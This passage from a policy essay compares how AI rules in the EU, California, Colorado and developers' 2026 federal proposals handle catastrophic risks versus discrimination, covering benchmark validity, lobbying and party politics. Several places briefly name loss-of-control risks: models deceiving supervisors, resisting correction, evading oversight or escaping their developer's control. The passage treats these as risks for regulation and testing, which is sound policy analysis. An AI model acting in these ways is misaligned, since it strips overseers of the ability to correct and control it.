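Political decisions also affect whether anyone acts on the number. In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against practices that have unequal effects without intent to discriminate. The order did not make selection rates harder to calculate, and it could not repeal the law that lets applicants sue.

### Why the ratio belongs to the hiring system

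The four-fifths rule measures the results of a whole hiring process. The developer of the underlying model doesn't know who will apply, what instructions the employer will give the model, or whether a manager will overrule it. The ratio can change even when the model and its scores stay the same. In this invented example, the employer changes only the score that an applicant needs:

| Passing score | Selected from the first group | Selected from the second group | Ratio |
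|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 90 of 100 | 80 of 100 | 0.89 |
| Middle | 48 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 0.63 |
| High | 10 of 100 | 4 of 100 | 0.40 |

The employer would satisfy the four-fifths rule with the low passing score and fail it with the other two. A regulator could not write a single ratio into a rule for the model, because the ratio changes with the passing score. This is the strongest point in the measurability explanation, and it gives lawmakers a reason to put some duties on employers.

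A developer can still test its model for bias before release. It can give the model thousands of pairs of job applications that are identical except for the applicant's name and compare the scores. A consistent gap would show that the model treated the names differently, although the test couldn't predict the selection ratio at any particular employer.

How much a model helps with weapons also depends on context, including the user's skills, the model's safeguards and the tools connected to it. In the laboratory trial, for example, 40% of the participants with access to AI never uploaded an image for the model to analyse, although they could have.

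Testers can try to find a worst case for a dangerous capability by removing the safeguards, recruiting skilled users and seeing how much the model can do. If it still can't help, most ordinary users probably won't get dangerous help from it either. Tests can't set a similar limit on bias, because an employer can always combine a fairly neutral model with a badly chosen criterion. A reassuring test of capability therefore supports a broader conclusion than a reassuring test of bias, provided the testers have found everything the model can do.

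### Do the tests measure the right thing?

A precise number is useful only if it measures what people care about. Social scientists call this construct validity, and *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) applies the idea to computer systems. A construct is something nobody can observe directly, such as fairness or the quality of a teacher. Researchers have to choose something observable to stand for it, such as selection rates or students' exam results, and they may choose poorly.

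*Gender Stereotype Reinforcement* (2020) summarises Jacobs and Wallach's seven components of construct validity:

- Face validity: the measure looks plausible.
- Content validity: it covers all the relevant parts of the construct.
- Convergent validity: it agrees with other measures of the same thing.
- Discriminant validity: it is not picking up something else as well.
- Predictive validity: it predicts outcomes that should be related to it.
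- Hypothesis validity: it supports what people already have good reason to believe about the construct.
- Consequential validity: using it has acceptable consequences.

Reliability is a separate requirement. A reliable test gives similar results when researchers repeat it, but those results can still be wrong, as with a bathroom scale that always adds five kilos.

Bias benchmarks often have weak construct validity. Some use pairs of sentences that differ mainly in the social group they mention, and test which sentence a model rates as more probable. *Undesirable Biases in NLP* (2022) describes earlier research that found many badly constructed examples in two such benchmarks, CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet. Even a well-made question about stereotypes may not predict whether a model will score job applications fairly.

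Biology benchmarks have similar problems. Hong and colleagues point out that current ones test factual knowledge and short tasks but not the practical skills that laboratory work requires, so their content validity, in Jacobs and Wallach's terms, is incomplete. Their predictive validity for novices is also doubtful, because models that scored very well on them did not clearly help the trial's participants complete the work. The best response was a laboratory trial, which is closer to the real danger but much slower and more expensive.

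For bias, the equivalent response would be to test models inside realistic hiring software and check the results against employers' records. This would be simpler in some ways, because researchers can compare their measures of discrimination with actual hiring decisions, whereas those who study catastrophic risks such as biological attacks have to rely on substitutes for the harm itself. Employers may refuse to share their records, but that is a problem of access rather than measurement.

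Chatbots and other generative AI are also difficult to evaluate because their answers are often long and varied, and researchers increasingly use a second AI model to grade them. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) examines this practice using Jacobs and Wallach's framework. If the grader agrees with human experts, that is good evidence that it applies the criteria as they would. But the criteria may still fail to capture discrimination, manipulation or loss of control, because the experts and the grader may make the same mistake about what a question measures.

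### More public tests for bias than for loss of control

The Code's drafters do not seem to have chosen its compulsory risks according to the tests available. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) found that those risks had close to the fewest tests in the benchmarks that developers commonly use. The study used an AI model to match 194,955 questions from six well-known benchmarks to the capabilities and tendencies that the Code lists as possible sources of systemic risk. In an initial check on a sample of 597 questions, the model's judgements agreed well with those of human experts.

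| Subject | Questions |
|---|---|
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 |
| Manipulating, persuading or deceiving people | 642 |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | 31 |
| CBRN capabilities | 17 |
| Acting autonomously | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Self-replication or self-improvement | 0 |
| Automated AI research | 0 |

About 29% of the questions were about bias, and nearly all of these came from BBQ, the stereotype test. Without BBQ, about 1,600 bias questions would remain, still far more than for weapons and hacking combined. Prandi and colleagues also point out that BBQ is mostly based on Western ideas of bias and does little to test combinations such as race and gender.

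According to the study's summary, benchmarks devote an average of 61.6% of their relevant questions to false statements and 31.2% to unreliable performance. These averages give all six benchmarks equal weight, so a set of 790 questions counts as much as one with more than 115,000. The paper also gives two totals for bias, 56,249 and 55,831, but the difference is too small to affect the comparison.

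The claim that public benchmarks cover manipulation well is more doubtful. Prandi and colleagues put coverage of this risk at 88.2%, but they counted questions on false statements, bias and several other subjects as evidence about manipulation. Getting a fact wrong is very different from changing a voter's mind, and only 642 questions, about 0.3% of the total, tested the ability to manipulate, persuade or deceive.

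The choice of benchmarks also affected the result. The six included a large benchmark designed specifically for bias but none designed specifically for weapons or hacking. The researchers left out SecureBio, a biology benchmark, although their own survey of company documents found that OpenAI and Anthropic used it. They also excluded confidential company tests and evaluations by specialist organisations such as METR. The study is therefore good evidence about the benchmarks that developers cited most often in public, but it can't show how much testing for weapons or loss of control took place in private.

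Newer public tests fill part of the gap. In *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) collected 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks, sorted them under the Code's four compulsory risks, including loss of control, and used them to compare 18 models. Public tests for loss of control therefore now exist, though Emmerson and colleagues found that coverage was still uneven.

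Scores for these risks also depend heavily on how researchers calculate them. Emmerson and colleagues reworded each question and placed it in simulated workplace situations, then scored models on both their average and their worst answer to each item. Scores were 14 to 37 points lower when only the worst answers counted. Deciding which matters more is a judgement about safety, and it could determine whether a model passes.

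Rewording can also change what a question measures. A human reviewer found that 83% of a sample of the changed items still tested the original harm, with the lowest rate for manipulation. Emmerson and colleagues say that reasonable experts may disagree about which benchmarks give the best evidence for each legal category. People make the same complaint about measuring fairness, but here it applies to risks that every signatory of the Code must assess.

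### What developers measure and what they publish

Developers' own reporting is another way to check this explanation. If difficulty of measurement were the main obstacle, companies should report least on the harms that are hardest to measure, and their reports should get better as measurement methods improve.

Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, 2025) examined 186 reports that developers released with their models and 248 later evaluations, mostly by outsiders. They scored each from 0 to 3 for how much detail it gave on seven subjects, including bias, privacy and environmental costs. Developers' reports averaged 0.77, while outside evaluations averaged 2.64. Outside researchers gave much more detail on bias, even though they usually had less access to the models.

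This comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap, because a paper about bias will naturally describe its bias test in detail, whereas a developer's report has to cover everything about a new model. The scores also measure how fully a report describes a test, not whether the test is valid. Still, they show that outsiders can run and document bias tests that developers often omit or barely mention.

Some companies also reported less over time. Meta published detailed results on bias for its early language models, including the first two versions of Llama, but only vague statements for its most recent release in the study. Reuel and colleagues found similar declines at Google and Anthropic. Across the industry, the average score for reporting on bias fell from 0.94 in the first quarter of 2024 to 0.32 in the second quarter of 2025, then rose to 1.09 in the next quarter, when the study covered only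 11 models.

Environmental costs are a clearer test, because electricity use is a physical quantity and companies had reported it before. The average score for this subject fell from 2.25 in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 three years later, although electricity use had not become harder to measure. One interviewee said the environment had become "a touchy subject" and that companies did not want to make themselves look bad.

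The ten people whom Reuel and colleagues interviewed gave differing explanations for the lack of reporting on bias. One said bias depended heavily on context and there were no evaluations for it, which supports the view that harms to rights are harder to measure. Another, who worked for a commercial developer, said bias was not a priority in the current political climate and "it's something we downplay". Interviewees also described difficulty evaluating several other social effects, and Reuel and colleagues think a lack of reliable methods partly explains the poor reporting on privacy. Ten interviews can't establish which reason matters most, but politics and reputation clearly affected what at least some developers measured and published.

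### How much of the explanation survives

Loss of control is the risk that the measurability explanation fits least well. The Code includes it in what *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) calls a "mandatory floor" of risks. Yet when the Code appeared, the commonly used benchmarks had no questions on several of the abilities most closely connected with loss of control. Researchers can test whether a model deceives its supervisors or resists correction, but they can't run a trial in which people lose control of an advanced AI system and then count how often this leads to disaster.

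A defender of the explanation could fairly object that the quality of tests matters more than their number, since one good test of a dangerous capability may be worth more than 50,000 questions about stereotypes. This objection has some force for weapons and hacking, where demonstrating that a model can do something dangerous may be decisive, but less for loss of control and manipulation, where researchers are still working out what to test.

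Severity explains better than measurability why binding rules cover loss of control. Governments often act against dangers whose probability they can't calculate. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, gives climate change, pandemics and genetic modification as examples. If lawmakers think an outcome could be disastrous and irreversible, poor measurement can be a reason to require more testing. They could make the same argument for large-scale discrimination, but only if they considered it severe enough.

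The drafting history also counts against the strongest version of the measurement explanation. The second draft of the Code still included discrimination among the risks developers had to address, and one criterion for choosing those risks was that developers could assess them.

Measurability explains the form of a duty and whom it binds better than it explains whether the duty should be firm. A selection ratio depends on an employer's applicants and passing score, so it makes sense for a rule based on that ratio to bind the employer. A developer can measure its model's capabilities before release, which makes it easier to write capability tiers into the developer's own policy. The Code's rules on measurable tiers reflect this difference. Neither point explains why a developer should have no firm duty to test whether its model scores identical applications differently.

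A mistaken or exaggerated belief about measurement could also have influenced the rules. OpenAI, for example, made measurability one of its criteria for choosing which risks to track. Officials who mostly spoke to people working on dangerous capabilities may have concluded that tests for those capabilities were more settled than they are. The public record contains too little about private discussions to show how common this belief was.

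Rules and money also affect which tests exist. Emmerson and colleagues built their public index around the Code's four compulsory risks, so it has no category for discrimination. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, helped fund the laboratory trial. The interviewee who spoke of downplaying bias told Reuel and colleagues that companies often run evaluations only if they help sell the product, affect business results, or "if regulation forces us". If that is typical, taking discrimination off the compulsory list also removed one of the main reasons for developers to get better at measuring it.

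## What the industry accepted and what it resisted

Events in California and Colorado only partly support the second explanation for the uneven rules, that AI companies tolerated duties on catastrophic risk but fought duties on rights. Companies fought strict duties on both kinds of harm, and both states ended up with lighter laws. But the discrimination law lost more of its substance, and when companies write their own proposals for advanced models, they ask for new duties on catastrophic risk and leave discrimination to other law.

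### Who pays for a rule and who gains

The American political scientist James Q. Wilson classified regulation by whether its costs and benefits fall on a few people or on many. A small group with a lot at stake usually organises, while a large group whose members each have little at stake usually doesn't. This gives four kinds of politics:

- Client politics: a few gain and many pay. The beneficiaries lobby, and hardly anyone notices the cost.
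- Entrepreneurial politics: a few pay and many gain. The companies that would pay fight the rule, so it normally passes only if a politician or campaigner can rouse the public.
- Interest-group politics: a few pay and a few others gain, and both sides organise.
- Majoritarian politics: nearly everyone pays a little and gains a little.

A rule on the most advanced models is a case of entrepreneurial politics, since a handful of developers would bear the cost of protecting everyone. A rule on AI in hiring or lending is closer to interest-group politics. Thousands of companies would bear the cost of complying, but many already belong to trade associations, and civil rights groups represent some of the people who would benefit.

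Wilson's scheme therefore predicts resistance to both kinds of rule. The cost to each company may explain why companies would accept one of them. They are likely to accept a duty that costs them little, because they already do most of what it requires and the penalty for failure is small. A rule that binds few companies also makes fewer opponents, and large developers can afford paperwork that would strain a smaller rival.

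According to the theory of regulatory capture, companies can even shape a rule to serve themselves. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that AI is especially prone to capture because the technology changes quickly, companies know much more about it than regulators do, and a few firms hold most of the resources. Officials who lack expertise turn to people who have it, many of whom work for the companies the rule would bind.

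Others doubt that technology companies want regulation at all. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that these companies have rarely lobbied for rules to keep out competitors. It also predicts that many other groups, including doctors, lawyers, teachers and media companies, will try to influence an AI regulator.

In 2024 Kevin Wei and colleagues published interviews with 17 AI policy experts about the industry's influence in the United States. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting (influencing which problems policymakers take up), and 13 mentioned direct advocacy. The experts worried mainly about weak regulation or none, but also about rules that overemphasise some goals at the expense of others, a concern close to the acceptability explanation. The interviews are good evidence of what informed people suspected, but they can't show that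 companies caused any particular rule.

### Lobbying on the EU code

In April 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate influence on politics, published an investigation into the drafting of the EU Code, based on interviews and lobby papers. According to Euronews (2025), they found that technology companies had "enjoyed structural advantages" and weakened the rules. About 1,000 participants could comment through plenary sessions and workshops, but the companies had more access to the drafting process.

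Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* quotes a confidential paper in which Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach" and a significant threat to AI innovation in the EU. Another lobby paper, *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, listed in the German parliament's lobby register, warned that the Code risked making "overly prescriptive, unnecessary and possibly dangerous rules".

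The complaints about access continued until the Code was nearly finished. The two campaign groups also prepared a complaint to the EU Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration, alleging that consultancies hired to support the drafting had conflicts of interest (Kroet, 2025, *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*). At the end of June, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, wrote that the Commission had given a few leading American companies privileged access as the process neared its end. The US government's mission to the EU also sent the Commission a letter opposing the Code.

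These two campaign groups were looking for undue influence and chose which documents to publish. The drafters also had an ordinary reason to meet developers more often than anyone else, because developers would have to carry out the rules. A company's access to the drafters doesn't establish what it asked for. Meta's complaint of overreach could have been about either the compulsory entry on discrimination or the heavy duties on weapons and cyberattacks, since the draft contained both.

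The final text suggests that companies had less success in limiting their duties than in shaping the list of compulsory risks, if they influenced that list at all. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports that the industry objected to mandatory outside evaluation because it went beyond the AI Act. Yoshua Bengio insisted that companies should not "grade their own homework". The requirement survived with exceptions, but it applies mainly to the four compulsory risks, and discrimination was no longer one of them by then.

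The day after the code of practice came out, Meta, Google and OpenAI had not decided whether to sign it, according to Agence Europe's *Following publication of code of practice on AI models, sector’s major players*. OpenAI and Google later signed. When Google did, its president of global affairs, Kent Walker, said he still worried about departures from EU copyright law, slower approvals and the exposure of trade secrets.

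Meta refused to sign the Code. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety chapter. It said it supported AI safety but called the copyright provisions an overreach and said other parts of the Act and the Code were harmful to innovation.

None of these three public statements objected specifically to the provisions on discrimination. But xAI's choice fits the acceptability explanation quite well. The company accepted the chapter with the strictest duties on catastrophic risk and refused the one that protects copyright holders, who can sue over training data. It was also about to publish a safety framework covering weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, so the chapter it accepted resembled its own plans.

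However, signing is weak evidence of what a company would accept voluntarily, because Article 55 of the AI Act applies equally to Meta, which did not sign.

### California's strict bill and its successor

In August 2024, California's legislature passed state senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to take reasonable care to avoid an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure causing at least $500 million of damage. It would also have required developers to have an annual outside audit and be able to shut a model down completely.

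A duty of reasonable care lets a court judge a company by a standard the company didn't write. If a developer followed its own safety policy, but the policy ignored a danger that any careful developer would have tested for, the state could have argued under SB 1047 that the developer broke the law. SB 53, which California passed a year later, mainly requires a developer to publish its own framework and follow it.

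SB 1047 also allowed much larger penalties than SB 53. If a violation of SB 1047 caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30% for later violations. For a model trained with $500 million of computing power, that would be up to $50 million for the first violation and $150 million for each later one. SB 53 limits penalties to $1 million per violation.

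OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047. Anthropic asked for amendments and, after legislators made some of them, said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Musk publicly supported it. The bill would not have bound most start-ups, but their founders and investors were among its loudest opponents because they feared that developers would stop releasing models for others to build on.

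Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September. In his veto message, which CSIS quotes, he said that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller models might be just as dangerous. That concern can't fully explain why he vetoed this bill but signed SB 53 in 2025, since SB 53 also covers only the largest models. The two bills differ much more in what they require of developers than in which developers they cover.

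Newsom's own expert group had since recommended transparency, so SB 53 could reflect its advice as well as pressure from companies. But the negotiations over later bills suggest industry opposition mattered too. According to CSIS, California's legislators added mandatory outside evaluation to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote. New York dropped a similar requirement from its RAISE Act after fierce opposition. None of the newer state bills that CSIS examined brought back the shutdown duty.

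Nearly all the duties became lighter, with the audits that Illinois requires from 2028 as the main exception, but the list of risks did not shrink in the same way. CSIS found that SB 53 added loss of control as a separate risk, and that later bills in New York, Illinois and Massachusetts did the same. Legislators narrowed the later laws in other respects, dropping a broad category of grave harm to public safety and raising the main damage threshold from $500 million to $1 billion.

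### Colorado's discrimination law and its replacement

Colorado's SB 24-205, which Governor Jared Polis signed in May 2024, set a similar standard of care for discrimination. It applied to AI used in important decisions about people, such as hiring, lending, insurance and school admissions. Developers of these systems and organisations using them had to take reasonable care to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination", meaning unlawful differences in treatment or impact. Organisations using the systems also had to run risk management programmes and assess the systems' effects.

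The law relied on Colorado's consumer protection act, which allows penalties of up to $20,000 per violation and counts each affected consumer separately. If a careless employer's screening tool had unlawfully disadvantaged 500 applicants, the maximum penalty would have been $10 million. Ordinary employers could face this liability as well as wealthy AI developers.

Polis expressed "reservations" about the law's effect on innovation and competition when he signed it, according to Kiowa County Press' *Elon Musk’s xAI sues Colorado over AI consumer protection law*. Many technology companies warned that they and others might avoid doing business in the state, according to Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation*. In August 2025 the legislature met in special session and delayed the law's start from February to 30 June 2026.

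xAI sued in April 2026 to stop the law. It argued that the ban on algorithmic discrimination was unconstitutionally vague, and it quoted doubts that Polis and five other prominent Colorado Democrats had expressed. The Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side. It argued that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection in two ways: by making companies prevent unintentional differences in outcomes between groups, and by exempting some discrimination intended to increase diversity. Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026) describes the intervention as consistent with the administration's wider opposition to state AI laws.

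No court ruled on these arguments. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* reported that xAI, the Justice Department and Colorado's own attorney general jointly asked the judge to suspend the deadlines because legislators might soon change the law. The judge agreed and also temporarily protected companies from penalties. HR Dive (2026) noted that xAI kept the right to challenge whatever replaced the law.

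Legislators introduced the replacement, SB 26-189, on 1 May, and both chambers had passed it by 9 May, according to FastDemocracy's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). Polis signed it on 14 May. The lawsuit probably added urgency to a change that the governor and many legislators already wanted. Taft describes several years of negotiations between people who wanted more protection for consumers and people worried about the cost, and CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* reported broad support from both parties.

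The new law removes the duty of reasonable care, the risk programmes and the impact assessments, as Morrison Foerster (2026) explains. Organisations must instead tell people when automated technology materially influences an important decision about them, explain an unfavourable result and give them access to human review. CFO Dive found that the text no longer refers to algorithmic discrimination.

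Companies did not get everything they might have wanted. The new law still covers a wide range of decisions. According to Holland & Knight (2026), it also cancels contract terms that would make someone else pay for a company's own discriminatory use of the technology. A software vendor therefore can't use a contract to make an employer pay for the vendor's own discrimination. Ordinary civil rights law still applies.

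| Law | Main duty | Who bears it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (2024) | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Developers of the most expensive models, with some duties for auditors and operators of computing clusters | Governor vetoed it |
| California SB 53 (2025) | Publish a safety framework, follow it and report critical incidents | Developers of the largest models | In force since January 2026 |
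| Colorado SB 24-205 (2024) | Take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination | Developers of high-risk systems and organisations using them | Legislature replaced it before it took effect |
| Colorado SB 26-189 (2026) | Give notice, explanation and access to human review | Developers and users of automated decision-making technology | Due to take effect in January 2027 |

xAI's case was still pending when the new law passed, and Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) warned that it could delay the January date.

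### Did companies resist the duty or the subject?

Both states began with a general standard of care that they could enforce, and ended with duties to disclose information and follow set procedures. Most of the leading developers opposed SB 1047, even though it concerned weapons and cyberattacks, which they had already promised to guard against. This suggests that companies don't object only to rules on rights, and that they also care a great deal about the form of a duty, especially whether a court can judge their conduct by a standard they didn't write.

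But Colorado gave up more. Under the 2024 law, if a hiring tool gave lower scores to applicants from one ethnic group, the state could have asked whether the developer and the employer had taken reasonable care to find the problem. Under the new law, a rejected applicant receives an explanation and can ask a person to review the decision. That may correct one decision, but nobody has to check whether the tool treats the group worse. In California, by contrast, a large developer must still publish how it assesses catastrophic risk and what it found.

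Existing practice can explain much of this difference. California's legislators could turn company safety frameworks into law because the big developers already had them. Colorado could not do the same for discrimination, because employers and software vendors had no policy as common that the state could have made them publish and follow. So a lighter law that only required current practice would have kept more substantive requirements on catastrophic risk than on bias.

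The number of companies affected also mattered. SB 53 binds a few developers, while Colorado's 2024 law would have reached employers, banks, insurers, schools and hospitals. According to Holland & Knight, the replacement contains special accommodations for several of these sectors, including health organisations, insurers, creditors and educational institutions. Under Wilson's theory, one would expect this pattern when many organised industries each have something to lose.

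Some opponents objected to the subject of the rules. Musk supported a duty of care for catastrophic harm in 2024, but two years later his company sued over a duty of care for discrimination. The Justice Department objected to requiring companies to prevent unintentional differences between groups. This objection concerns one theory of discrimination and would not apply to a rule about bioweapons. According to Bloomberg Government, the department's involvement was the Trump administration's first move in court to limit states' power to regulate AI. The case shows that hostility to rights duties did not come only from industry, so what companies would accept can't fully explain the result.

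Two pairs of laws are also too few to separate these causes. California and Colorado have different economies, and the laws differed in scope as well as subject. A cleaner comparison would need a narrow duty of care on discrimination that applied only to the largest model developers, and neither state tried one.

### What companies proposed in 2026

Companies' own proposals are better evidence of their preferences than their reactions to other people's bills. In June 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each published a plan for federal regulation of advanced AI.

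OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) covers cyberattacks, CBRN weapons, loss of control and self-improving AI. Under the plan, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal AI testing body, would evaluate the most capable models before release. CAISI could recommend safeguards but not block a model, and a developer could release its model if CAISI missed its deadline. Congress would override state laws on the same risks. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) observed that OpenAI had specified this override in far more detail than the measurement methods and thresholds the rest of the plan depends on.

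Anthropic (2026) published its framework eight days later. It covers biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated research, but not discrimination, and explains that harm from the risks it covers is severe, hard to reverse and plausible in the near term. Anthropic went further than OpenAI on enforcement, since one of its options would let an agency forbid further releases by a developer that broke the rules. It also wanted Congress to leave state law alone outside a few specific functions. In an accompanying essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that political institutions were moving far too slowly for the technology.

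Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) explicitly separates the two kinds of harm. For the most advanced models, Google suggests an industry-funded organisation under federal oversight, with standards for cyber and CBRN capabilities. For everyday uses of AI, it wants the government to rely mainly on existing law, on the principle that anything illegal without AI is also illegal with it.

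Even so, Google supports some binding rules on everyday AI. It wants federal law to ban gamified rewards in chatbots for minors and to require generative AI services to use watermarks. On privacy, it asks lawmakers to encourage protective technology and develop technical standards, which is a weaker duty. Its list of public priorities includes jobs, children, energy, privacy, reliable information and creators' rights, but not discrimination. It does, however, favour meaningful human oversight of critical employment decisions.

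OpenAI would let states keep legislating outside frontier safety, and Anthropic would preserve states' existing powers, so leaving discrimination out of a plan for advanced models does not amount to opposing civil rights law. But the omission still affects the agenda, which the experts in Wei and colleagues' study mentioned most often as a channel of influence. When three leading developers give Congress detailed plans about the same few dangers, legislators can start from a worked-out text on catastrophic risk, but they have no equivalent from these companies on bias in the underlying model.

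Anthropic's next proposal was weaker. In October, Politico published a confidential draft bill the company had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the bill would have let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. The thresholds for deaths, injuries and damage matched California's. The bill would have overridden state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but not those on child safety or civil rights.

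Even for these dangers, the Commerce Department would have needed a court order to block a model. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) points out that the court would have had to consider how blocking the model might harm its developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode noted that the draft did not require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. Outside evaluators could certify themselves, although Anthropic's June framework had suggested exploring licensing them. Anthropic replied that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

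Hashim thinks Anthropic was protecting itself from an unpredictable government. The administration had effectively restricted the company's most capable models in June, so Anthropic had recent experience of officials using their discretion. If Hashim is right, Anthropic was concerned about who would have power over it and on what grounds. That fits the evidence from California that companies resist open-ended standards.

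Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) made a broader complaint after the June proposals. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* says no existing law or proposal requires a developer's safety practices to address the risks adequately. This is fair to the state laws but less so to the EU Code, which requires risks to be acceptable, though each company sets its own criteria.

In November, Amodei (2026) proposed much heavier duties in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He called for legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and auditing, and evaluators working inside the companies, and would limit how fast AI can be used to build better AI. Under one of these limits, companies would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help develop the next. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reported a "chilly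 reception" outside Anthropic.

These limits differ from what most companies already do and could cost a developer a lot of revenue, so Anthropic's support for them contradicts the prediction that companies accept only duties that cost them little. Anthropic may support them because slowing everyone down protects a company already near the front, but a company trying to burden its rivals with strict rules would be unlikely to have circulated the October draft a few weeks earlier. Amodei's five principles, like the earlier plans, concern the dangers of weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. None of the companies' 2026 proposals would require a developer to hold back a model because it scored identical job applicants differently.

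## Who campaigned for which rules, and what surveys show

The best evidence for the third explanation, coalition politics, comes from the United States. Republicans and Democrats can both back rules against AI-assisted weapons as national security measures, but they disagree about what counts as discrimination. Voters don't seem to have asked for these uneven rules, because in surveys people worry more about immediate harms than about extinction.

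### Three civil society groups in the EU drafting

Early in 2025, between the second and third drafts of the EU Code, CSIS's *Talks on the EU AI Act Code of Practice* divided the civil society participants into three groups:

- Effective altruists and long-termists, who try to do the most good with limited resources or give great weight to the distant future. They wanted strong safety measures for the most advanced models and warned of existential risk.
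- Consumer and human rights organisations, which cared more about privacy and fundamental rights in the shorter term.
- Organisations of copyright holders, which wanted developers to disclose their use of copyrighted material so that the owners could enforce their rights.

All three wanted stricter and more detailed duties, and companies said many of these were unfeasible or went beyond the AI Act. Industry experts made up only about a fifth of the participants. CSIS thought this endangered the Code, because a text written "against" the industry would have no legitimacy. Corporate Europe Observatory later complained that companies had privileged access to the drafters. Both can be right, since a small group can still get more meetings than a large one.

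The second draft gave each group something. For the first group, it required developers to review their safety frameworks every six months instead of every year. For the most severe risks, it also required them to put roughly as much effort into drawing out a model's abilities as into their leading non-safety research projects. But it limited outside evaluation before release to certain cases, which disappointed the long-termists.

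Rights groups and copyright holders gained from the same passage on training data. It would require developers to tell the authorities how they acquired the rights to their data and how they dealt with copyrighted works, personal data, child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images in their datasets.

The groups were therefore natural allies on disclosure and outside checks. They were more likely to be rivals over the list of compulsory risks, because each risk on it required scenarios, tests and safeguards, and companies could refuse to sign a code they found too demanding. Unlike copyright holders, who had a separate chapter, rights groups needed a place on that list, in a chapter built around methods that the extreme-risk advocates knew best.

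This rivalry is an inference from the structure of the Code. CSIS does not report that any extreme-risk group asked the chairs to remove discrimination, and the civil society letter protesting the removal contains no request to shorten the rest of the list. Advocates of catastrophic-risk rules could have benefited from a short list without campaigning for one.

### Why security unites the American parties and discrimination divides them

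Politicians who disagree about most things can agree that a chatbot should not help anyone make a biological weapon. They don't have to settle what a fair society looks like first. They can also give different reasons for the same rule, such as protecting the public, keeping ahead of China or holding large companies to account.

Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the FRONTIER Act, a House bill on advanced AI, and its sponsors gave several of these reasons. Republican Rep. Scott Franklin's office said the bill would protect Americans from catastrophic risk, strengthen national security and keep the United States the global leader in AI. A release from Democratic Rep. Lori Trahan's office quoted one of the bill's backers as saying that innovation and guardrails were both "necessary to stay ahead of our adversaries".

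A rule on discrimination has to define it, and the parties disagree on the definition. Many Democrats want companies to look for practices that put a group at a disadvantage, even unintentionally. Many Republicans see this as pressure to treat people differently by race or sex, and the Justice Department raised that objection against Colorado's 2024 law. Republicans also use "bias" to mean a model's political slant. In July 2025, President Trump issued an order titled "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which required federal agencies to buy only language models that were truthful and ideologically neutral.

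Harms to rights could also get binding rules. In July 2022, a House committee voted 53 to 2 for a federal privacy bill that banned discriminatory uses of personal data and required large companies to assess their algorithms. Its successor, the American Privacy Rights Act, at first included a similar section on civil rights and algorithms. Legislators deleted the section in June 2024, as IAPP's *A view from DC* reported. The deletion turned civil rights groups against the bill without winning enough new supporters. Republican leaders had other objections, and the committee cancelled its vote a week later.

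Supporters of frontier rules also built campaign organisations across party lines. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, and Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman, set up Public First in 2025 to back candidates who favour AI safeguards. Anthropic gave Public First's political arm $20 million in February 2026. Opponents of strict rules had more money at that point, so money alone can't explain why frontier rules advanced. The opponents' fund, Leading the Future, had started with more than $100 million from backers such as the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

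### How governments re-sorted the harms

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 already gave private developers firmer duties on catastrophic risk than on discrimination, even though Biden was a Democrat who had made civil rights a priority. It required companies to tell the government when they were training the most powerful models and to share the results of their safety tests. On discrimination, it mostly told agencies to write guidance, for example on tenant screening and on hiring by federal contractors, and to set rules for the government's own use of AI.

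President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term. This ended both developers' reporting duty and the instructions on civil rights, so at first the new administration did not favour either kind of rule. Three days later, another order called for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas".

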